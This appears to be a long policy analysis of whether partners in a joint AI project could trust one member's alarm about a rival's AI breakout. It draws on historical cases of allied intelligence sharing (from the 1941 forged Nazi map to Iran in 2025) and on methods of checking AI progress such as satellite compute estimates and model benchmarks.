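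The letter, which came first, appeared to be from Elías Belmonte, Bolivia's military attaché in Berlin, and described a Nazi plot to seize power in Bolivia. British agents said in June that they had intercepted it from a German courier named Fritz Fenthol, a real person whom Brazil later interned for three years. William Stephenson's intelligence office in New York came up with the idea for the map. The historian Nick Cull explains in Mental Floss' *The Astounding Counterfeit Nazi Invasion Map You’ve Never Heard Of* that the forgers started from genuine German maps of South America and redrew the borders to upset as many people as possible.

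In his *Address for Navy and Total Defense Day* on 27 October, Roosevelt (1941) told the country that he had a secret German map dividing South America into five vassal states, one of which included the Panama Canal. He then argued for arming American merchant ships and removing restrictions in the Neutrality Act. Germany called the map a fake, but it would have done so even if the map had been genuine, so the denial gave the Americans almost no evidence either way.

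The National Interest's *The History of Fake News* compares the map with the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico three American states for joining a war against the US. Britain gave the Americans the telegram with a false story about how it had obtained it, to hide that it was breaking American codes. Many Americans suspected a forgery until Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, confirmed that the telegram was his. So a member that lies about its source may still be telling the truth about the rival.

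#### Why trust carried the lie

*Embedded Deception* (Brown, Lupton and Farrington, 2019) uses the British case to explain why friendly states pass on fabricated intelligence and why the recipients accept it. It argues that honest sharing depends on close personal ties and a record of meeting each other's expectations. The same ties and record make deception easier, because the recipient is unlikely to question what it receives. The motive to deceive arises when a partner fails to meet expectations, as Roosevelt did when he failed to provide the escorts.

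There is good evidence for how the map reached Roosevelt. Stephenson had become a close friend of William Donovan, Roosevelt's intelligence coordinator, and handed him the map in person. Donovan took it to the president without asking many questions, because it gave him a scoop over the FBI and the military services.

The evidence that broken promises motivated the forgery is weaker. Britain was losing ships at an unsustainable rate and needed the US in the war, so it might have forged the documents even if Roosevelt had kept every promise. A fairer test would compare Britain with an equally desperate state whose ally had not let it down. Lupton nevertheless warns that abrupt changes in US trade or alliance policy today could give the country's friends a reason to deceive it. If the argument is right, a member of a joint AI project that felt cheated over its share of chips or profits would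 deserve closer scrutiny, even if its record was good.

#### Who was deceived?

The Americans had some ability to check British claims, though they are often said to have had none because British intelligence was so much stronger than theirs. The State Department judged British material on Latin America to be forged and complained to the British embassy. Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, warned his superior to be "a little on our guard against false scares." According to The National Interest, nobody told Roosevelt about these doubts. The Military Intelligence Museum says that American officials recognised the Belmonte letter as a forgery within weeks and decided to keep quiet.

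Roosevelt himself may have suspected that the map was forged. Cull notes that he crossed out a reference to its "undoubted authenticity" in a draft of the speech. But when a journalist later asked about the map, he called its source undoubtedly reliable. If he did suspect a forgery, he helped deceive Congress and the public. The leader of one partner in a joint AI project might similarly find a false alarm useful for persuading a reluctant parliament.

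Colgate University reports that American officials acted on the forgeries, for example by setting up military cooperation with Bolivia. But Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six weeks after the speech, so nobody can tell whether the forgeries would have helped bring the US into the war.

### Iraq's mobile laboratories, 2002–03

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the US said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, controlled access to him. It sent about 100 reports to the Americans and shared the intelligence with MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, according to the BBC's *Chilcot report*. The Americans and MI6 both asked to speak to him directly, but the Germans refused.

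In this case, unlike the other four, one state held the evidence and others raised the alarm. Germany, which held the evidence, opposed the war. It may also have had its own reason to keep its allies away from Curveball. Kundnani (2011), drawing on a book by the journalist Bob Drogin, reports that Curveball told the BND Iraq was using German-made equipment, and that a senior official panicked because German companies had been involved in chemical weapons production before. The US government wanted support for an invasion, and Britain was preparing a public dossier on Iraqi weapons.

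Curveball had invented his story, and Iraq had no such laboratories. A US commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that his reports had been the central basis for American assessments of Iraq's biological weapons. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission's wider verdict that the US intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programmes.

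#### How much of it was deceit?

Curveball clearly lied, but it is harder to judge how governments handled his story, partly because it changed as they passed it on. The official British Iraq Inquiry quotes an earlier review, the Butler Report, which found that his claims, correctly reported, did not support the judgement that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agent. If MI6 had been able to talk to him from 2000 onwards, the main evidence for that judgement would not have existed. Direct access would have helped even without exposing his lie, because it would have shown that the reports went beyond what he had said.

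Five senior officers of Germany's BND told Drogin and Goetz that they had warned American intelligence that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. The officers were speaking after the failure and had reputations to protect, but their account agrees with the Butler Report's finding that the allies were relying on more than Curveball had said.

John McLaughlin, former deputy director of the CIA, says in his statement that when Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations, he did not know that some of the material came from a likely fabricator. He also says he and Powell's staff spent much of their time removing unreliable material, including a good deal that policy officials had added. So even by his account, people outside the agency were trying to make the case look stronger than the evidence allowed.

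Powell's presentation certainly overstated how much anyone knew. It showed detailed colour graphics of trucks that Curveball had only roughly sketched. *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) recounts the Iraq Inquiry's finding that British public statements conveyed more certainty than the intelligence assessments did. These overstatements show false confidence, but not necessarily an intent to deceive.

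The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objects that the same report describes two CIA analysts losing their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball. One of them had reported serious doubts from Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003. This was after the invasion, so the episode helps explain why the agencies took so long to admit their error, but not why they had believed Curveball beforehand. The admission came in May 2004, 14 months after the invasion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*.

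#### Why two governments counted as one source

By early 2003, both London and Washington had spoken publicly about the laboratories, but this was circular reporting, since both governments relied on the same man, Curveball, whom neither had been allowed to question. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had called Curveball's information "an additional and new factor" and put it in the dossier of September 2002.

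Other British evidence also came from very few people. The Iraq Inquiry repeats Butler's finding that two main sources supplied more than 80% of the human intelligence reports that materially influenced British assessments of Iraqi deception and concealment. Serious doubts later emerged about several British sources. In July 2003 MI6 withdrew the intelligence from one of them, whose reports it had issued on 11 and 23 September 2002, just before the dossier came out.

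The one independent check came from United Nations inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time they left the following March. Governments already sure the weapons existed took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well, which meant that no failed search could count as evidence against the warning.

### The Syrian reactor, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the White House photographs of a building in the desert of eastern Syria. Some, taken inside the building, showed what looked like a nuclear reactor of the kind North Korea had built at Yongbyon. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it.

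Israel had an obvious interest in the answer, and the Americans had recently gone to war over weapons that did not exist. This time they could check much of Israel's claim. American satellites had already photographed the building, but the images did not show what it was for. Analysts could match the ground photographs to those images and to what they knew of Yongbyon, and they concluded with high confidence that the building was a reactor.

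The analysts had only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. A reactor can produce plutonium, but making a bomb also requires a plant to separate the plutonium and people working on a weapon, and the analysts had found neither. They thought the reactor was most likely meant for weapons, since it seemed useless for generating electricity, but they had little direct evidence.

Bush later wrote that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons programme. He proposed to expose the reactor and put diplomatic pressure on Syria, with force in reserve. Israel bombed the building on its own on 6 September 2007. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

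The US therefore believed Israel's evidence but still refused its request. Bush needed to know what Syria intended to do with the reactor, which he could not learn from photographs. Israel's decision to strike alone, at the risk of war with Syria, showed that it believed its own warning, but this came too late to inform the US decision.

### The warning about Ukraine, 2021–22

In the autumn of 2021 the US and Britain came to believe that Russia might be preparing to invade the whole of Ukraine. They wanted their allies to plan a joint response and Ukraine to prepare its defences. In November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, put the case to the intelligence chiefs of NATO, and the head of MI6 supported her. Most of the people in the room were sceptical, according to The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026), which drew on more than 100 interviews.

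Russia invaded from several directions on 24 February 2022, trying to take Kyiv and replace the government. The French ambassador to Ukraine found out when missiles woke him. Bruno Kahl, the head of the BND, had flown into Kyiv the evening before for meetings, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out.

#### What the allies could see

The allies had satellite images of the Russian build-up. They also had soldiers' social media posts, which helped amateur investigators follow the troops. Russia's intentions were much harder to check. Huminski notes that the US did not give many of its European allies the raw intercepts and reports, which made the French and Germans more doubtful. One European foreign minister told The Guardian that the Americans had really tried to warn them, but had also said, "You have to take our word for it."

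Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, disagrees that secrecy was the problem. He says that the evidence shown to allies was overwhelming and that nothing held back would have changed their minds. The French ambassador's account partly supports him. The ambassador said France had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. But the withheld material might have helped answer that question, so Sullivan's claim is difficult to test.

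Britain's support for the American warning was only partly independent. Britain had its own sources, but it had also seen most of the American intelligence, and officials told the BBC that the two countries had gathered and analysed the material together. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of Britain's confidence came from the United States.

#### Why they doubted it

The failure in Iraq was one reason for the allies' reluctance. The same foreign minister told Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, about having believed the Americans in 2003. John Foreman, the British defence attaché in Moscow, also blamed that failure.

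But many of the doubters would probably have been wrong even if they had fully trusted the Americans, because they thought an invasion would be foolish. A British defence intelligence official said that the Europeans began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't. Such a difference in priors can matter more than any difference in trust. If two governments both think a warning is ten times as likely when an invasion is coming as when it is not, the warning will raise a prior of 30% to 81%, but a prior of 2% to only 17%.

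Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, call the French mistake "mirror imaging", or assuming that an adversary reasons as you do. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had better options. It was right about the cost. Poland made a similar mistake despite having good sources in neighbouring Belarus. They showed that the Russian troops there were mostly poorly supplied recruits, so Polish intelligence took the troops for a diversion. It changed its mind in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new information about the same troops.

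Missed dates made the warning less convincing. Officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and President Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Kahl later said that the Americans and British had been wrong about timing before. Yet the US had also said, accurately, that Putin had not made a final decision. A government can prepare an attack for months and order it a few hours beforehand, so when a predicted date passes without an attack, that is only weak evidence that none is being prepared. Gustafson and colleagues also describe governments that believed the warning. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, reported that Russian forces would be ready from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision.

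#### Why Kyiv played it down

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had a reason to dislike the warning whether or not it was true. He feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and estimates of the economic cost exceeded $15 billion. In November he sent a senior official to a European capital to tell its leaders that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to pressure Russia. The French and Germans were telling Kyiv that the warnings were nonsense. Each side's doubts could reassure the other, although neither had seen evidence that Russia would hold back.

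Independent evidence did not change Zelensky's mind either. In February Ukrainian border guards intercepted a message in which the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus said that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky heard the recording and remained unconvinced, according to a source quoted by The Guardian. One official recalled that others were uneasy but thought it safest to agree with the president.

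Even if Zelensky had believed every word of the American briefing, he could have decided either for or against warning the public. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded the army, says Ukraine should have declared martial law by February at the latest so that he could move troops. A general in military intelligence thinks that after a public warning millions would have fled and the country would probably have fallen.

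#### What the Americans and British got wrong

The two governments that foresaw the invasion also expected Russia to win quickly. Haines thought Kyiv would fall within a couple of weeks. This mistake affected their decisions. Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's defence minister, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November 2021, and it refused. He compared the Americans to people who pity a dying neighbour but won't pay for expensive medicine.

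One cause was that they knew the Russian plans in such detail that they relied too heavily on Russia's own estimates of its army. An American official said that the Russian system rewards people for making things sound better than they are. Similarly, if managers in a rival's AI programme exaggerated their progress to their superiors, even an honest member with a source inside the programme could pass the exaggeration on to its partners.

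### Iran's nuclear programme, 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken new steps to turn it into weapons. He said Iran could have a bomb within a year, or perhaps a few months. Israel wanted the US to join the attack because only American bombers carried bombs heavy enough to reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain.

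The claim about uranium was easy to check because IAEA inspectors had been measuring Iran's stockpile. In May they reported that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the level used in weapons. By the agency's rule of thumb, that was enough for about nine bombs if Iran enriched it further. The claim about recent weapons work was much harder to check. A few days into the war, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

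American intelligence agencies had reached a similar view before the war. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in March that they did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon or that its supreme leader had authorised one. She also said Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. President Trump said in June that she was wrong and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. Gabbard then said Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to. On 22 June the US bombed Fordow and two other sites.

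Gabbard's two statements are compatible, since a country may be able to build a bomb quickly without having decided to, but they give very different impressions of how urgent the danger was. Partners in a joint AI project could face the same confusion if one report gave how long a rival would need after deciding to attempt a breakout, and another gave when it was expected to succeed.

The months after the war did little to settle whether Iran had meant to build a bomb. The IAEA later put the stockpile on the eve of the attack at about 441 kilograms, so the part of the warning that others could check was accurate. But Iran restricted inspections and kept the agency out of the bombed enrichment sites, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was. Acting on the warning had made it harder to find out whether it was true, and a review of a veto suspension could face the same problem.

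### The cases compared

| Case | Who held the evidence | What that state wanted | What partners could check | What they believed | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and letter, 1941 | Britain | American entry into the war | Little, though some officials suspected forgery | Roosevelt presented the map as genuine | Britain had forged both |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Germany, while the US raised the alarm | Germany: control of its source. US: support for an invasion | UN inspectors' findings, but not the source himself | Britain accepted the claim; German officials doubted it | The source had lied |
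| Syria, 2007 | Israel | An American air strike | The building, using US satellite images | The US accepted that it was a reactor but was unsure about weapons | It was very likely a reactor |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | US and Britain | Allied and Ukrainian preparation | Troop movements, but few of the secret plans | Estonia accepted the warning; France, Germany and Kyiv doubted it | Russia invaded but did not win quickly |
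| Iran, 2025 | Israel | American help with its attack | The uranium, but little of the alleged weapons work | US agencies saw no decision to build a bomb; Trump thought one was close | The uranium existed; the months after the war did not settle Iran's intentions |

The table cannot show how often allies deceive one another. A government forged evidence in one of the five cases, but these cases are well known because a war or a scandal followed, and historians rarely write about the accurate reports that allies exchange every day. The table may also omit forgeries that nobody has discovered. The public learned that the British documents were fake only many years later.

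### What separated belief from disbelief

In several of these cases, leaders' reactions depended on whether the news suited them. Roosevelt was looking for a way to persuade a reluctant country, and the map gave him one. The American and British governments of 2002 were already making a case against Iraq. Zelensky had good reason to hope that the 2021 warning was false, as did the French and German leaders, who were still trying to negotiate with Putin. This suggests that partners should examine their own interests as well as those of the member reporting the threat, because dreading a confrontation could distort their judgment as much as wanting an excuse for one.

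Syria is an exception to that pattern. Bush did not want another crisis over hidden weapons in the Middle East, and his agencies had good reason to be wary, yet they accepted that the building was a reactor. They could compare Israel's photographs with their own. In 1941 and 2002, by contrast, leaders accepted decisive evidence from a document or a person that their own government had not tested.

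In the three later cases the partners mostly agreed about the physical facts. The US accepted that Syria had a reactor, the French could see the Russian troops, and the IAEA had measured Iran's uranium. They disagreed about what the rival meant to do. An alarm about AI might be even harder to agree on, because outsiders may also disagree about what a given data centre or model can do.

Whether a partner believed an alarm depended more on close ties than on whether the alarm was true. Donovan trusted Stephenson in 1941 and was deceived. Britain accepted the American view of Iraq in 2002, which was wrong, and shared the American view of Ukraine in 2021, which was right. Germany doubted both alarms, so it was right about Iraq and wrong about Ukraine. A partner that always or never trusts an ally will sometimes be right by luck, but its reaction gives the others no evidence about whether a particular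 alarm is true. Poland's late change of mind would have been more useful to a fellow doubter because it followed from Poland's own new information.

None of these governments needed its allies' votes to act. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor after the US refused to, and the US and Britain could send weapons to Ukraine while France and Germany still doubted that a full invasion was coming. Under the rules in Forethought's plan, four doubtful founders could have blocked a suspension. A true alarm would probably have failed if the founders had been as doubtful as Europe was in early 2022. A member that was certain of its evidence would then have had to choose between accepting the vote and acting outside the project, as Israel acted without the US in 2007.

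## What can outsiders know about a rival's AI progress?

Over Syria, Ukraine and Iran, allies mostly agreed about what a rival had built or moved but disagreed about what it intended to do. Much the same is true of AI. Anyone who buys satellite images can see a data centre being built, and anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. But few people outside a company know how good its unreleased models are, how it trains them or what it plans to do with them.

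| Evidence | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, power and cooling | Anyone with satellite images | Which chips are inside and what they are computing |
| Chip supply | Governments, and researchers who follow sales and company filings | Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad |
| Released models | Anyone, if the weights are public | What the developer has held back |
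| Unreleased models and training methods | The developer's staff and whoever they tell | Whether the person talking is right |
| Intentions | A few leaders | Whether they will change their minds |

### Counting chips from above

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power by buying satellite images and counting the cooling units. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building's computers can use.

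The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have so few cooling towers that they probably hold no powerful AI chips, so counting buildings alone would have overestimated the site's computing capacity. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower and the blurred colours of moving fans suggested that the site was running, although one of the four buildings had not yet shown any sign of activity.

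Epoch AI relied on weaker evidence to estimate the number of chips from the power capacity. It assumed that Huawei installs chips four months after selling them, and used its own estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. Epoch AI estimated the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

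Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the uncertainty about Horinger gives a range of 3% to 12%. Even that wide range would refute a member's claim that the two sites were equal. Partners can also check the estimate over time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which new satellite images could support or contradict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* calls such images a layer of independent verification. They are especially useful to an alliance when the group interpreting them publishes its calculations and isn't trying to win a vote.

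A whole country is much harder to measure than one site. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells such data, so it has an interest in finding fault with other estimates. It puts China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts and America's at 56, but these totals include data centres that do no AI work. The difference in AI chips is probably larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

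Satellites cannot reveal who is renting the chips in a data centre. Researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much computing power China makes and buys, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, but do not know how much it rents from cloud companies. Those companies do not publish what Chinese customers use, and may not track it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using computing power unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers. If so, an American statement about China's total computing power could be partly guesswork, even if it came from an intelligence service.

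### Testing released models

Several leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so an allied government can test those models on its own machines without relying on Washington or Beijing. However, its choice of tests can change its estimate of Chinese progress by months.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It treated models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

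p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would succeed about 93% of the time on a question that DeepSeek V4 would get right half the time.

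DeepSeek's own results made the same model look only about two months behind. Both sets of results could be accurate, because DeepSeek had reported tests on which its model did well. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science questions, so it had no reason to think DeepSeek had invented that figure.

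CAISI may also be biased, because it belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI. It chose its tests before it saw the results, which limits its ability to favour one side. But an ally can't repeat a private test, because the questions are kept secret to stop developers from training their models on the answers.

Independent evaluators estimate that open-weight models are two to four months behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts the days from when a public proprietary model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open-weight model with the same score came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because another 29 days had passed. A Mozilla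 report found that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

| Model | Who measured | Gap behind US models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's results, as interpreted by CAISI | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days at release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
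| Chinese open-weight models | Mozilla | 4 months |

Some of these differences are real, since the estimates cover different models and dates. Others come from the method. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights, so counting from that date would cut Raschka's 64 days to 52. The choice of index also matters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on another scale, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, but Fable 5.1 scored at least as high on the index Raschka used. A member could therefore choose a true figure to suit its argument, citing two months to raise alarm or eight months to reassure its partners.

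An overall figure can also hide a large gap in the ability that worries the alliance most. On 20 July 2026, analysts were suggesting that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Three days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

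That assessment is also a useful precedent for partners, because two allied governments tested a rival's model together without having to reveal a source inside the company.

### What only insiders know

A released model shows the minimum its developer can do. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured how well the model could write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. A test of the public version could therefore understate what the company had. Raschka says that both Chinese and American companies may have reached a given score in private before they released anything.

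A data centre reveals even less about how its owner is using it. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from forbidden ones. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside Horinger are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

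An insider's words sometimes leak. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses in detail the company's computing power, its training and Huawei's systems. It compares several of his technical claims with company disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. Partners could test a defector's story in the same way. They might catch a careless liar, but a well-informed one would make only claims that fit the public evidence.

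Even an honest insider may not know when a breakout will happen. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise a model's own developers, and that the relationship between computing power and performance is poorly understood. A spy who obtained the rival's exact schedule could therefore still misjudge the date by a year.

A rival is near breakout only if it has enough chips, has a method that works and has decided to go ahead. Partners can check the chips fairly well, but their information about the method and the decision will come mostly from spies, intercepts and defectors. An alarm about breakout therefore depends mainly on evidence that only one member may have seen.

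Public evidence is usually better at refuting an alarm than at confirming it. Suppose partners would see a huge new data centre in 95% of cases where breakout was near, and in 60% of cases where it was not, because companies also build them for ordinary business. Seeing one would raise a 10% prior probability that breakout was near to only 15%, but seeing none would cut it to 1.4%. Seeing none is less reassuring if the rival can rent computing capacity instead of building it. If renting lowered the 95% to 70%, seeing none would cut the probability from 10% to only 7.7%.

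### The distillation dispute

The US is already warning other governments about Chinese AI on evidence those governments can only partly check. A State Department cable of April 2026 contained instructions to warn them about models distilled from American ones, according to Satter's report. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web (September 2026).

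China rejects the accusation, ABC News reported. In talks in July, its officials also defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (November 2026). A government can, without contradiction, defend a technique and deny that its companies misused it. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

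Partners can test a Chinese model and may find that it writes or makes mistakes like an American one. This would be weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the developer could have picked up American models' output from the public web. Records of which accounts sent unusual numbers of questions to American models would be better evidence, but the American companies that hold them compete with the companies under suspicion. The Chinese companies' training data could settle the question, but they have their own reasons not to show it.

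People also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors. According to Maier, Moonshot credits much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement to more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The official may want to play down China's own research, and Moonshot has a commercial interest in promoting it.

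If Chinese companies depend mainly on copying American models, as the official said, they will find it hard to overtake American companies, and the US could slow them by guarding access to its models. A Chinese breakout would then be less likely, which weakens the case for raising an alarm. If distillation is only one factor, the Chinese companies are better at their own research, and an alarm is easier to believe. A member that said in one briefing that a rival was only copying, and in the next that it was months from breakout, would need to explain what had changed. It might have a good answer, because a company could use copied abilities as the starting point for original work.

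#### How allied governments responded

Allied governments have cooperated with the American campaign on AI, but some also want their own technology so that they depend less on the United States. The State Department announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI under Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. But the European Union stressed its digital sovereignty, and an Emirati minister spoke of "strategic autonomy". Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, called the push for sovereignty backward and counterproductive.

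The signatures are poor evidence that these countries believe the accusation about distillation. The declaration concerned the opportunities of AI, and the US plans to exclude countries that also sign up with the other side, Reuters reported. A government might sign to keep its access to American chips, whatever it thought of American intelligence. Likewise, a country may use cheap Chinese models without having concluded that the warning is false.

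### Access to the leader's own models

To measure the gap between the leader's models and the rival's, partners need to test both. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said in a panel discussion reported by Axios that the decision left the AI industry "frozen in place". The European Union's remarks about digital sovereignty followed that decision. The Emirati minister said it was too early to tell how such controls would affect the spread of American technology.

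Anthropic continued to release new models despite the controls. Raschka's comparison lists Claude Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, and the later Fable 5.2 as publicly available. But public release does not guarantee every allied government the access it would need for serious testing, and the US had shown that it could restrict foreign access at short notice. Axios reports that experts complained the US government was improvising such decisions.

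A member can make a rival look alarmingly close by saying nothing about its own best work. Suppose the best public Chinese model is three months behind the best public American model, and an American company has an unreleased model five months ahead of that one. If the Chinese companies have nothing better in private, the true gap is eight months. A member that wanted a suspension could truthfully report a three-month gap between public models. Partners who could test only public models would confirm that figure and become more confident in a misleading answer.

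The joint assessment of Kimi K3 has a milder form of this problem, because the published figures do not name the American models. Readers can repeat the tests on Kimi K3, but they cannot be sure which American models to compare it with. A joint AI project could solve part of the problem by letting every member test the project's models. It would not help with models that a member's companies or military kept outside the project.

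### Rivals misjudged in both directions

According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several scientists who built the first atomic bomb came to believe that mistaken assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the American project less cautious. For example, the project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had excellent physicists. In 1942, however, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The Allies found strong evidence of this only in November 1944, when American investigators captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg. That autumn, the Allies had also worried about aerial photographs of new industrial plants near Hechingen, where German physicists were working, but the plants were for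 extracting oil from shale. The American project continued after the papers were captured, because by then it had momentum and other purposes, and it tested a bomb eight months later. Partners should therefore not assume that a suspension would end as soon as the alarm proved false.

During the missile gap, the US found it difficult to test Soviet boasts, including Khrushchev's claim that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Photographs from the first American spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, did much to correct the overestimates of Soviet forces. Such boasts can mislead even an honest intelligence service. Chinese AI companies have a commercial reason to look strong, and DeepSeek's model seemed six months more advanced on the tests DeepSeek chose than on the tests CAISI chose.

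Governments have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

Observers made both kinds of mistake about DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. R1 performed well and DeepSeek reported a low training cost. Commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Hastings-Woodhouse cites later analysis suggesting that R1's performance was predictable from known trends, and notes that the reported cost is disputed. If that analysis is right, the people whom R1 surprised had expected too little of China. Many then overreacted. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best American models, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024.

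Hastings-Woodhouse treats the episode as evidence that Western observers tend to overestimate Chinese progress. This fits the panic, but it doesn't explain why R1 came as a shock. The more useful warning for partners may be that opinion can change much faster than the technology. A member that wanted a suspension would find the others more receptive in the week after a surprise like R1, even if the rival was no closer to breakout than an informed person would have thought the week before.

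The same news can also support opposite policies. Several analysts argued that R1 strengthened the case for export controls on chips but did not show that the US should speed up its own development. Similarly, partners who accepted every fact in a warning about a rival could propose slowing the rival instead of suspending their own vetoes.

### A separate unit to watch the rival

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a US government AGI project to keep the division that tracks rivals strictly separate from the teams that build the AI. If the builders also judged how close a rival was to AGI, they might exaggerate its progress to justify moving faster. The division could be part of the Department of Defense, like the Office of Net Assessment, which used to analyse long-term military trends.

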